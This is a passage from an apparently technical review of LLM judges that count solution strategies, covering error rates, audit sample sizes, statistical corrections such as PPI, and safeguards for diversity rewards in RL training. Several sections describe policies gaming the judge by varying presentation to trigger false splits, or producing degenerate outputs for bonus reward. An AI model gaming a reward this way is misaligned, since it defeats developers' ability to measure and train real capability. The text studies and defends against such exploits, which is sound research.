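| Solutions in the sample | Highest e | Resulting s | Highest m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (four per strategy) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 0.66% |
| 16 (eight per strategy) | 1.25% | 2.5% | 0.16% |
| 64 (32 per strategy) | 0.31% | 0.62% | 0.010% |

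If the sample is eight times as large, e must be eight times smaller and m about 64 times smaller. The limits on e are also stricter for a policy that uses fewer strategies. If it uses only one, 10% of the true count is 0.1 clusters, and the highest tolerable e halves.

The limit on m depends heavily on the clustering rule. With first-member comparison and four solutions per strategy, the count falls to one only if the judge wrongly merges all four solutions that use the second strategy. The chance of that is m⁴, so m could be as high as 56%. But this rule is more sensitive to independent false splits, and s would have to stay below about 3.5% to keep the average count within 10%.

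A judge that sees the whole group can also meet the requirement with a high m. If it merges the two strategies completely in 10% of groups and makes no other mistakes, its m is 10%, about 15 times the limit for independent errors.

Counting strategies requires far higher precision than 0.9, the level above which transitive closure is safe by Pavani and colleagues' rule of thumb. They proposed the rule for pair scores in databases, not for counts of clusters. With 32 solutions per strategy and no false splits, a precision of 0.9 for "same" verdicts corresponds to an m of about 11%, a thousand times the limit in the table.

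Other measures stay accurate at higher error rates. False singletons add about 16e to cov@16, so at an e of 1.25%, a score near 2 stays within about 10% of its true value, however many solutions the evaluator draws. The bias of the pair share is s(1 − D) − mD, which lies between −m and s. If s and m are both below 5%, the pair share is within 0.05 of its true value at any level of diversity.

### Ranking two policies

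Errors that affect two policies equally cancel when an evaluator subtracts one count from the other. If policy A is truly more varied than policy B, the judge ranks them correctly on average as long as

bias of B − bias of A < true count of A − true count of B

where the bias is the average amount by which the judge's count exceeds the true one. A judge that adds 0.2 to B's count alone reverses any true lead smaller than 0.2. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove the corresponding condition for success rates when an evaluator corrects every AI agent's score with the same error rates.

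Cov@16 multiplies any difference in e between the policies by 16. In Lee and colleagues' results, the base model led GRPO by 0.516, and a difference in e would have to be about 3.2 percentage points to explain that lead. The policy trained with DIVER's equation reward led GRPO by only 0.098, which a difference of 0.6 points could produce.

Some of these leads are also much harder to check than others. If e is about 3% for both policies, an evaluator needs about 215 independently checked solutions per policy to measure the difference in e to within 3.2 points, and about 6,000 to measure it to within 0.6 points.

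The evaluator has to take those solutions from each policy's own output, because a judge's error rates can vary with what it is grading. Ameur and colleagues report an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-labeled attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Three judges detected 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent whose attempts are longer could therefore score lower even if its identity is hidden from the judge, although length may not be the only cause of the drop.

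In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every score with the same pair of error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The largest bias in success rate was 0.245, or nearly 25 percentage points. When they used human labels for a random sample of each agent's attempts, the largest bias fell below 0.003.

A judge's error rate may also depend on which policy it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because judge and model often choose the same wrong answer. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for each pair of judge and model. The judge and the policy were both Qwen models in the training experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether sharing a model family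 affects verdicts about strategies.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove a difference in bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare responses from nine chat systems in 4,000 cases that also had a human vote. Agreement between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the worst judge, samples of up to 100 verdicts did not reliably recover the human preference in 16 of 23 comparisons between systems.

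### Paying a reward

Training can shift a policy toward solutions the judge gets wrong, so the judge's average error rate on the policy's current output is a poor guide to its error rate later in training. Suppose judge A isolates 5% of solutions regardless of how the policy writes them. Judge B isolates 1% of solutions in the policy's standard style but 60% of those with a varied presentation, which are 1% of the output. B's average is about 1.6%, roughly a third of A's.

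B is still the more dangerous judge. In the earlier break-even example, varying the presentation yields more reward than trying a new strategy with a 50% success rate once it causes false splits about 47% of the time. B's false-split rate is above that threshold, while A does not reward one presentation more than another.

The limit therefore applies to the highest false split rate among all the styles the policy can learn to produce, including those it rarely uses before training. For a new strategy that succeeds only 30% of the time, the limit falls to about 18%, which is still looser than the limits for counts. Below the limit, a style can still spread among solutions that use the usual strategy, but the new strategy earns more reward.

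Experiments with correctness rewards also show that the same error rate can have different effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while reversing some test results. When they reversed all the results for a random 20% of groups of attempts, the model stayed within one percentage point of a model trained without errors. The confidence interval included losses of up to 2.9 points, and the researchers caution against treating 20% as a general threshold.

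Reversing individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate. The best score was 0.864 with 10% of attempts reversed, 0.891 with 10% of whole groups reversed, and 0.900 without errors. Plesner and colleagues explain that whole-group reversals leave a useful signal because each one changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage shrinks but keeps its direction.

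Errors that a policy can trigger have no comparable safe rate. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a checker's initial error rate didn't predict how training ended.

A persistent error doesn't always grow during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming problems whose standard tests consistently accept some wrong programs. Over 400 steps, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat for two models and fell for the third. For the main model, training with more thorough tests improved the pass rate on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points more than training with the standard tests.

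Zhang also showed that a checker's average error rate can hide which problems it fails on. Before training, checking 16 of the model's programs per problem predicted well which problems would later produce wrong rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). A strategy judge could likewise have a low average s but split the usual strategy in almost every group on a few problems.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures are a poor guide to whether GPT-5.2's 85% agreement with people about strategies is enough, because the cited judges decided whether answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that accuracy on a fixed test predicts the outcome of training only coarsely.

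### What an audit can establish

Suppose an auditor checks n same-strategy pairs and finds no false splits. If the true rate is s, the chance of this result is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − s) is about −s when s is small. If the judge makes no errors, the upper limit on its false split rate is about 7% after 40 pairs and about 3% after 100. With one error in 100 pairs the limit is 4.7%, and with two it is 6.2%.

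An auditor who insists on no errors will also reject many judges that meet the limit. A judge whose actual false-split rate is 1% has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 pairs.

Confirming the limits for counts takes many more pairs, particularly for false merges:

| Solutions in the sample | Error-free same-strategy pairs needed | Error-free different-strategy pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
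| 8 | 60 | 455 |
| 16 | 120 | 1,820 |
| 64 | 480 | 29,000 |

Checking the finished clusters is more practical. If the system keeps two strategies apart in 29 out of 29 independent groups, the chance that it joins them is below 10% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This test works for any clustering rule, even when the judge's errors are correlated. But people have to sort every solution in each group, and the result applies only to groups with a similar mix of strategies.

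A random sample can't set a limit for a reward, because it may miss the style that misleads the judge. Testing a known style is much easier, but it's hard to know which styles to test. If the judge isolates none of 16 independent solutions in a given style, its false split rate for that style is probably below 18%.

#### Why pairs from one problem count for less

The rule of three assumes independent verdicts. Eight solutions with the same strategy form 28 pairs, and if the verdicts on those pairs were independent, finding no errors would limit s to about 10%. But if the judge errs by isolating individual solutions, there are only eight chances to see an error. Finding none then allows an e of up to 31%, which corresponds to an s of about 53%.

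Separate pairs from the same problem can share errors too. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when verdicts within a problem are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. With k verdicts per problem, n verdicts are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for the failures of answer checkers across eight attempts at a problem, though differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of it. If the same value applied to strategy verdicts, 100 verdicts with eight per problem would be worth about 21.

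Lee and colleagues' test set has about 40 same-strategy pairs, two from each problem. At that correlation between pairs from the same problem, they would give about as much information as 26 independent pairs. Even if the judge got every pair right, its false split rate could still be as high as 11%. An auditor who can test only 40 pairs therefore learns more by taking one from each of 40 problems than two from each of 20.

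Treating related tasks as independent can also make equally good systems appear different. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 software tasks, ten from each of 40 code repositories. They found at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations when the analysis treated tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when it grouped them by repository.

The auditor also has to choose the items fairly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing items for human labeling at random, labeling at least 30 per condition and tuning the judge on separate data. Thirty labels may be enough to help correct an average, which is the paper's purpose, but a judge that makes no errors on 30 pairs could still have an error rate of about 10%.

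Stopping an audit as soon as the results look good also creates false confidence. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals after each new case, every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulated audits.

### When the human labels are uncertain

An audit can't measure a judge's errors more finely than its labels allow. Suppose each annotator mislabels a share h of pairs, independently and equally often in both directions. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

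agreement = (1 − h)² + h²

Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, which implies an h of about 11%. On a balanced test set, 11% of the pairs that one annotator labels "same" would actually differ. A perfect judge would call those pairs different, so its apparent false split rate would be 11%. Its apparent false merge rate would be the same.

| Human labels | Agreement | Apparent error rates of a perfect judge |
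|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, whether a strategy is present | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, algebra | 91% | 5% |
| Lee and colleagues, all pairs | 80% | 11% |
| Lee and colleagues, geometry and counting | 67% | 21% |

(Yang and colleagues' coders compared solutions with a list of strategies, so their row applies to pairs only loosely.)

A second label reduces the problem. Under the same assumptions, both annotators would be wrong on 1.6% of the pairs they agree on, or about one of Lee and colleagues' 64 undisputed pairs. One of GPT-5.2's two errors on those pairs could therefore be a labeling mistake. The 1.6% would be higher if annotators tended to make the same mistakes.

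Limiting the audit to undisputed pairs makes the labels more reliable, but a judge has to decide the disputed ones too. If either label is reasonable for the 16 disputed pairs among the 80, the pair share of the test set could vary by 0.2 without anyone making a mistake. Adding more pairs would not narrow that range unless the evaluator first defined the boundary between strategies more precisely.

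A faulty reference can also make a judge or checker look worse than it is. Zhang's stricter tests rejected 2,821 of the main model's programs that the standard tests had accepted, but a review using rules decided by people confirmed only about 48% of them as wrong. An auditor who treated the stricter tests as correct would have overstated the standard tests' errors about twofold.

When several judges all disagree with a person, either side could be wrong. In Han and Kim's study, three judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the cases where each chose a winner, compared with 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice. Han and Kim could not tell these explanations apart because they had only one vote per case.

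Published judges fall short of the strict limits for counts, or at least have not been shown to meet them. On a balanced set of pairs, a judge at the limits for both e and m would agree with a perfect reference on about 97% of pairs for eight solutions and 99.7% for 64. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each matched the human reference on 85% of pairs, so at least one of each judge's two error rates is 15% or more.

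GPT-5.2 reached 97% on undisputed pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to nearly 100%, and would probably be wider if it accounted for pairs that come from the same problem. As noted earlier, its false-merge rate m on those pairs could be about 6%, nearly ten times the limit for eight solutions under transitive closure. Checking the limits for 64 solutions would require labels with error rates well below 0.6% for false splits and 0.01% for false merges, but the people in these studies disagreed with each other on 7% to 33% of decisions.

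## Which corrections and safeguards reduce the bias?

An evaluator can correct a biased measurement afterwards by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with human labels. When the measurement is used as a reward, safeguards must work during training, because the policy learns from each mistaken verdict immediately. Changing the judge or the clustering rule can help in both cases, but most of these changes reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

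### Inverting the pair-share formula

Since the expected observed share is s + (1 − s − m)D, an evaluator who knows s and m can solve for the true share:

D = (observed share − s) / (1 − s − m)

Suppose a judge labels 40% of a policy's pairs different, and it is 85% accurate on a balanced test. The corrected share depends on which errors make up the other 15%:

| s | m | Corrected D |
|---|---|---|
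| 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The evaluator therefore needs separate estimates of s and m, and errors in those estimates add uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected share, which in the notation used here is:

[obs(1 − obs)/n + (1 − D)² s(1 − s)/n_same + D² m(1 − m)/n_diff] / (1 − s − m)²

Here obs is the observed share, n is the number of pairs the judge compares, and n_same and n_diff are the numbers of pairs that humans labeled as same and different. The judge can compare thousands of pairs, which makes the first term negligible, but only more human labels reduce the other two. With 40 labeled pairs of each kind, the 95% interval for D in the middle row of the table runs from about 0.24 to 0.47.

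If people instead labeled 80 random pairs from the policy and the evaluator ignored the judge, the interval would be slightly narrower, from 0.25 to 0.46. When s and m are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only if the judge is more than about 85.4% accurate. Just above that limit, it can do so only when D is close to 0.5. The paper estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

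The paper also shows how to reduce uncertainty with a fixed number of labels. After a pilot of about ten same-strategy pairs and ten different-strategy pairs, the evaluator shifts the remaining labeling to the kind that contributes more uncertainty. For a policy with an observed share of 0.2 and a judge with equal, fairly low error rates, the best set contains about four same-strategy pairs for every different-strategy pair.

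Estimating the error rates once and using them for several policies also saves labels, but it is risky. Fiedler tried this on the biology comparison described earlier, in which Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points but Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate rates for each model gave Gemma an estimated lead of −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

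Even a perfect correction of the pair share doesn't correct a cluster count, because policies with different numbers of strategies can have almost the same D. For example, D is about 0.18 for a policy that uses three strategies in 90%, 8% and 2% of its solutions, and also for a policy that uses two strategies in 90% and 10%. The count also depends on how the errors combine within a group, which s and m don't describe.

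### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating s and m. Suppose an evaluator wants the pair share of one policy and draws 2,100 pairs at random, each from a different problem. The numbers are invented:

1. The judge labels 2,000 of the pairs and finds that 40% are different.
2. People and the judge both label the other 100 pairs. People find 37 different pairs and the judge finds 42, because it makes ten false splits and five false merges.
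3. On these 100 pairs, the judge's share is 5 percentage points too high.
4. The evaluator subtracts those 5 points from 40% and reports 35%.

The 95% interval is about ±7.8 points, compared with ±9.5 points for the 100 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share of the 2,000 − judge's share of the 100)

With λ = 1, this is 0.37 + (0.40 − 0.42) = 0.35, as before. The variance is lowest when λ is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 0.36 and an interval of ±7.0 points. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would require about 180 pairs.

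When the judge is hardly better than chance, the best λ is close to zero, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels. The inversion formula would instead divide by a number close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that even ordinary PPI has lower variance than the inversion in large samples. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

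PPI needs labels for a random sample of pairs from the policy being measured. Lee and colleagues balanced their set of 80 pairs and drew the solutions from other models, so those pairs would not be suitable. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, if the true share differs between the labeled pairs and the rest, PPI is no longer valid, but the inversion is still valid as long as s and m stay the same. Both s and m may change during training, so it is safer to label new pairs from each policy the evaluator wants to measure.

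Most versions also assume that the evaluator chooses which pairs to label without looking at earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An evaluator who labels more pairs where the judge looks unreliable needs a newer version that allows for this.

PPI can also correct a cluster count, because it works with averages and needs no model of the errors. Suppose the judge's cov@16 averages 2.0 over 150 problems. People then sort the same solutions for 30 more problems, chosen at random from the same source, and their cov@16 is 0.3 lower than the judge's on average, so the corrected figure is 1.7. If the difference between people and judge has a standard deviation of 0.6 across problems, the uncertainty from using only 30 problems is about ±0.2. This method is laborious because people may have to sort up to 64 solutions per problem.

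### Merging when in doubt

The easiest change is to instruct the judge to merge doubtful cases, which should lower s and raise m. Lee and colleagues gave their in-loop judge this instruction, but the policy still ended up with fewer strategies by the held-out judge's count.

Giving the judge a larger reasoning budget may not help much. Lee and colleagues found that it brought little improvement, so they switched off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning.

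### Several judges

Asking the same judge several times removes only the part of its error that varies from one answer to the next. A panel of different judges can do more if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have s = m = 0.15 and err independently:

| Rule | s | m |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 15% | 15% |
| Majority of three | 6% | 6% |
| "Different" only if all three agree | 0.3% | 39% |
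| "Same" only if all three agree | 39% | 0.3% |

Only the majority vote reduces both errors. The third rule would suit a reward vulnerable to false splits, but it would merge many strategies that really differ. If the judges always made the same mistakes, both error rates would be 15% in every row. Majority votes on separate pairs can contradict one another, so the system still needs a clustering rule.

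GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each misjudged 15% of Lee and colleagues' 80 pairs. They disagreed on at least ten pairs, so both were wrong on at most seven. When they agreed, their error rate was therefore at most 10%. An evaluator could accept the verdicts on which both judges agree and have people judge the remaining pairs.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small human-labeled set to decide which judges to include. It classes a judge as a "copy" if it adds no information beyond the existing panel, a "complement" if it improves the panel overall, and a "specialist" if it helps only on certain kinds of example. Zhu and colleagues recommend ignoring copies and sending specialists only the examples they suit. A judge that is particularly good at geometry, where Lee and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, could be a useful specialist for identifying strategies.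 Zhu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, code and other judging tasks, but not on clustering solutions by strategy.

### Checking a merge before accepting it

The compromise that Pavani and colleagues tested joins two clusters only if no comparison between their representatives is negative. On the settlements data, its precision was 0.989, compared with 0.720 for transitive closure.

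Verification can reduce false matches but increase missed ones. On the citation records in Cora, it raised precision from 91.4% to 99.4%, but the published scores imply that recall fell from about 86% to 78%.

The same tradeoff would apply to strategy clusters. Comparing three representatives from each of two clusters takes nine judgments. If s = 0.1 and the errors are independent, the judge gets all nine right only 39% of the time (0.9⁹) when the clusters are halves of one strategy, so a rule that merges them only if all nine judgments match would usually keep them apart. If the false-split and false-merge rates are both 10%, a majority vote would make either error less than once in 1,000 cases. Majority voting loses this advantage if one cluster's notation misleads the judge in every comparison.

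Lauren and colleagues propose an adjustment to address both errors. They remove weak links before clustering, then join clusters connected by at least one very strong link. A strategy judge would have to give a reliable confidence score with each verdict for this to work.

### Matching solutions to a fixed list

Yang and colleagues use two AI coders to match each solution to a list of known strategies, with four worked examples in the prompt. The coders label a solution "novel" if no entry fits, and "uncertain" if it is too vague or overlaps several entries. They also judge whether the solution is valid and its result correct. People settled the 184 of 924 cases in which the coders disagreed.

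The list can also record which variants belong together. For the tower problem described earlier, Yang and colleagues classify both complementary counting and generating functions as casework. Such notes give a judge less reason to treat a reformulation as a new strategy.

A closed list of strategies, without a "novel" option, limits the bias from false splits but doesn't remove it. Suppose a policy always uses one of three listed strategies, and the judge has a 3% chance of assigning each solution to one of the other two. With 64 solutions, the judge reports 2.2 strategies on average, compared with 2.9 if each misjudged solution formed its own cluster. With 256 solutions, the averages are almost 3.0, the most the list allows, and 8.7.

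The ceiling also leaves out strategies that nobody listed. Yang and colleagues' four models together used 175 of the 217 listed strategies and 50 valid unlisted ones, so about 22% of the strategies they found were unlisted. That share was 38% in combinatorics and 8% in algebra.

When measuring diversity, Yang and colleagues give valid new strategies their own labels and revise the list when model solutions reveal a missing distinction. In a reward, this would allow false splits again, because an odd write-up that matches no entry could earn the bonus for a new strategy. A developer could put all unmatched solutions in one cluster, or withhold the bonus until a person has approved the new entry. Both rules limit false splits, but the first merges new strategies that really are different, and the second ignores them until they are approved.

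*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* used a closed set of strategies in a reward for optimization problems, but for written mathematics this remains a proposal.

### Correcting the reward by known error rates

Researchers have tested several defenses on rewards for correct answers, but few on rewards for strategies:

| Safeguard | Status for strategy rewards |
|---|---|
| Merging when in doubt | Tested by Lee and colleagues; the held-out count still fell |
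| Smoothing the reward | Tested by Lee and colleagues; no benefit |
| Separate cluster for degenerate responses | Used by Orney and colleagues |
| Capping the bonus | Used in DIVER, originally for surface rewards |
| Correction by known error rates | Tested on correctness rewards; a proposal for strategies |
| Several in-loop judges, retraining, paraphrase tests, stopping rules | Proposals |

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections for checkers that make random mistakes. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. The "backward" correction makes the average reward equal to the true one. For a reward of 0 or 1, this formula does so:

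corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

This applies the pair-share inversion to one reward at a time. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.

The "forward" correction reweights the training update and needs only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected answers a weight of −(1 − b), so the average weight for right answers is zero. In the same example, a right answer averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and right answers become more likely by comparison.

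Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved reasoning under artificial and real checker errors, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. The backward correction shifts and rescales every reward equally, so it has no effect if a developer applies it before GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

The formula could make a difference in DARLING, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the earlier example with six solutions of one strategy and two of another, random errors with s = m = 0.1 reduced the rarer strategy's expected advantage from 0.43 to 0.34. Dividing by 1 − s − m = 0.8 restores it to 0.43.

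#### Why the correction fails when the policy can change the rates

The formula uses one error rate for all solutions, but a policy can learn to write in a style that the judge mislabels more often. Suppose all the correct solutions use the same strategy, but the judge wrongly labels a standard write-up as different from 5% of the others and a varied one as different from 40%. With a perfect judge, both would have a diversity score of zero.

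If 5% of the solutions are varied, the average s is about 0.07. With m = 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.07 from every score and divides by 0.83. The subtraction affects both styles equally, but the division widens the gap between their scores from 0.35 to 0.42, which increases the incentive to vary the presentation.

Updating the average error rate widens the gap. If training raises the share of varied solutions to 60%, the average s becomes 0.26 and the divisor falls to 0.64, so the gap grows to 0.55. Using a separate error rate for each of the two styles would remove the gap, but the developer would have to know which styles cause the judge's errors and label enough examples of each.

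Cai and colleagues add an appeals step that estimates the rate of false rejections during training. In a strategy reward, a false rejection corresponds to a false merge. To detect exploitation, a developer would instead need a stronger judge or a person to check some of the "different" verdicts that earned a bonus.

### Limiting what a false split can earn

Lee and colleagues' smoothed reward narrows the difference between small and large clusters, but it did not help. This may be because smoothing weakens the incentive for rare strategies as well as for false splits. GRPO can also cancel the smoothing when it divides by the standard deviation, just as it cancels the size of a bonus. This happens, for example, if eight correct solutions share a strategy and the judge wrongly puts one in its own cluster.

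A cap on the bonus has the same weakness. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, but the judge labels one of them as different. With a bonus of β/n, where n is the number of correct solutions given the same label, the mislabeled solution's advantage is higher than that of the other correct ones by 1.26 when β = 1 and by 0.18 when β = 0.1. But if all eight are correct, the difference is 3.02 for both values of β. The cap reliably limits the exploit only if the developer stops dividing by the standard deviation or withholds the bonus from groups where every answer is correct.

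Lee and colleagues put their judge rewards into DIVER and kept the rest of its setup. DIVER's cap therefore presumably applied there too, but it did not preserve the number of strategies.

Another option is to cap the number of strategies that can earn a bonus on each problem. If a problem has three known strategies and the cap is three, a policy that writes one strategy in eight styles could earn at most three bonuses. It could still earn all three without learning a second strategy, and any real fourth strategy would earn no bonus.

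Orney and colleagues limit a cruder exploit they observed, in which a policy sometimes gave the final answer without working or produced unintelligible text. Their judge puts all such responses in one reserved cluster, so together they count as at most one strategy. This doesn't stop exploits that look like ordinary solutions, and the judge makes a false merge if it mistakes a very short but valid solution for a degenerate one.

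### Testing the judge with paraphrases

A paraphrase test changes how a solution looks but not its strategy. Lee and colleagues used rewritten solutions to test text-based measures of diversity, and the same solutions could also test a judge. Some change only local wording or notation, and others also change the overall presentation, for example from compact to wordy.

A paraphrase should use the same strategy as the original, so if the judge labels the two different, it has made a false split. Because nobody has to label these pairs, a developer could test many styles and estimate the false-split rate s for each. If 100 independent pairs in one style produce no errors, s for that style is probably below 3%. People should still check a sample of the paraphrases, because a rewriting model may replace the decisive step and change the strategy.

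A judge that always answers "same" would pass this test. The developer therefore also needs pairs with different strategies and similar wording, such as two short solutions to the quadratic that differ only in the line where one factors and the other applies the formula.

Paraphrasing could also protect the reward directly if a model rewrote every solution in one standard format before the judge saw it. This would remove many of the differences that cause false splits. But it could also obscure real differences and raise m, and the policy might learn to influence the rewriter instead.

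A paraphrase test is most informative when it uses solutions the policy produces during training. If the judge's count drops sharply after a model rewrites them, part of the original count probably came from wording. In the rephrasing test mentioned earlier, Tiwari and colleagues found such an effect in a reward for reasoning steps.

### Retraining the judge or stopping the run

A developer could also collect pairs of solutions from the current policy, have people label them, and retrain the judge on those labels. Pairs on which the in-loop and held-out judges disagree would be a good place to look for mistakes. The training set should include enough pairs with different strategies, because if the two solutions use the same strategy in 90% of pairs, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "same".

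Retraining the judge would have to start early, because in Lee and colleagues' 1/√n run the order of the two judges flipped within the first few steps. It would also have to continue, because a judge trained to ignore one misleading style may still be misled by the next.

A held-out judge can at least provide a warning, and is cheap to run. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 per policy to have GPT-5.2 cluster up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems, so checking ten points in a training run would cost about $70.

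A threshold for stopping the run is hard to set because plain GRPO also moves the gap between judges. Stopping a run when the gap moves 0.2 further than in a GRPO control run would have caught all three of Lee and colleagues' judge rewards. But the same rule would have raised a false alarm for DIVER's text reward, under which the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude moved 0.23 further than under GRPO, although neither model had set that reward.

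People could check such an alarm by labeling some of the pairs on which the judges disagree. The held-out judge should also not be used to choose reward settings or checkpoints. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest held-out count tends to select policies whose solutions the held-out judge wrongly splits into separate strategies.
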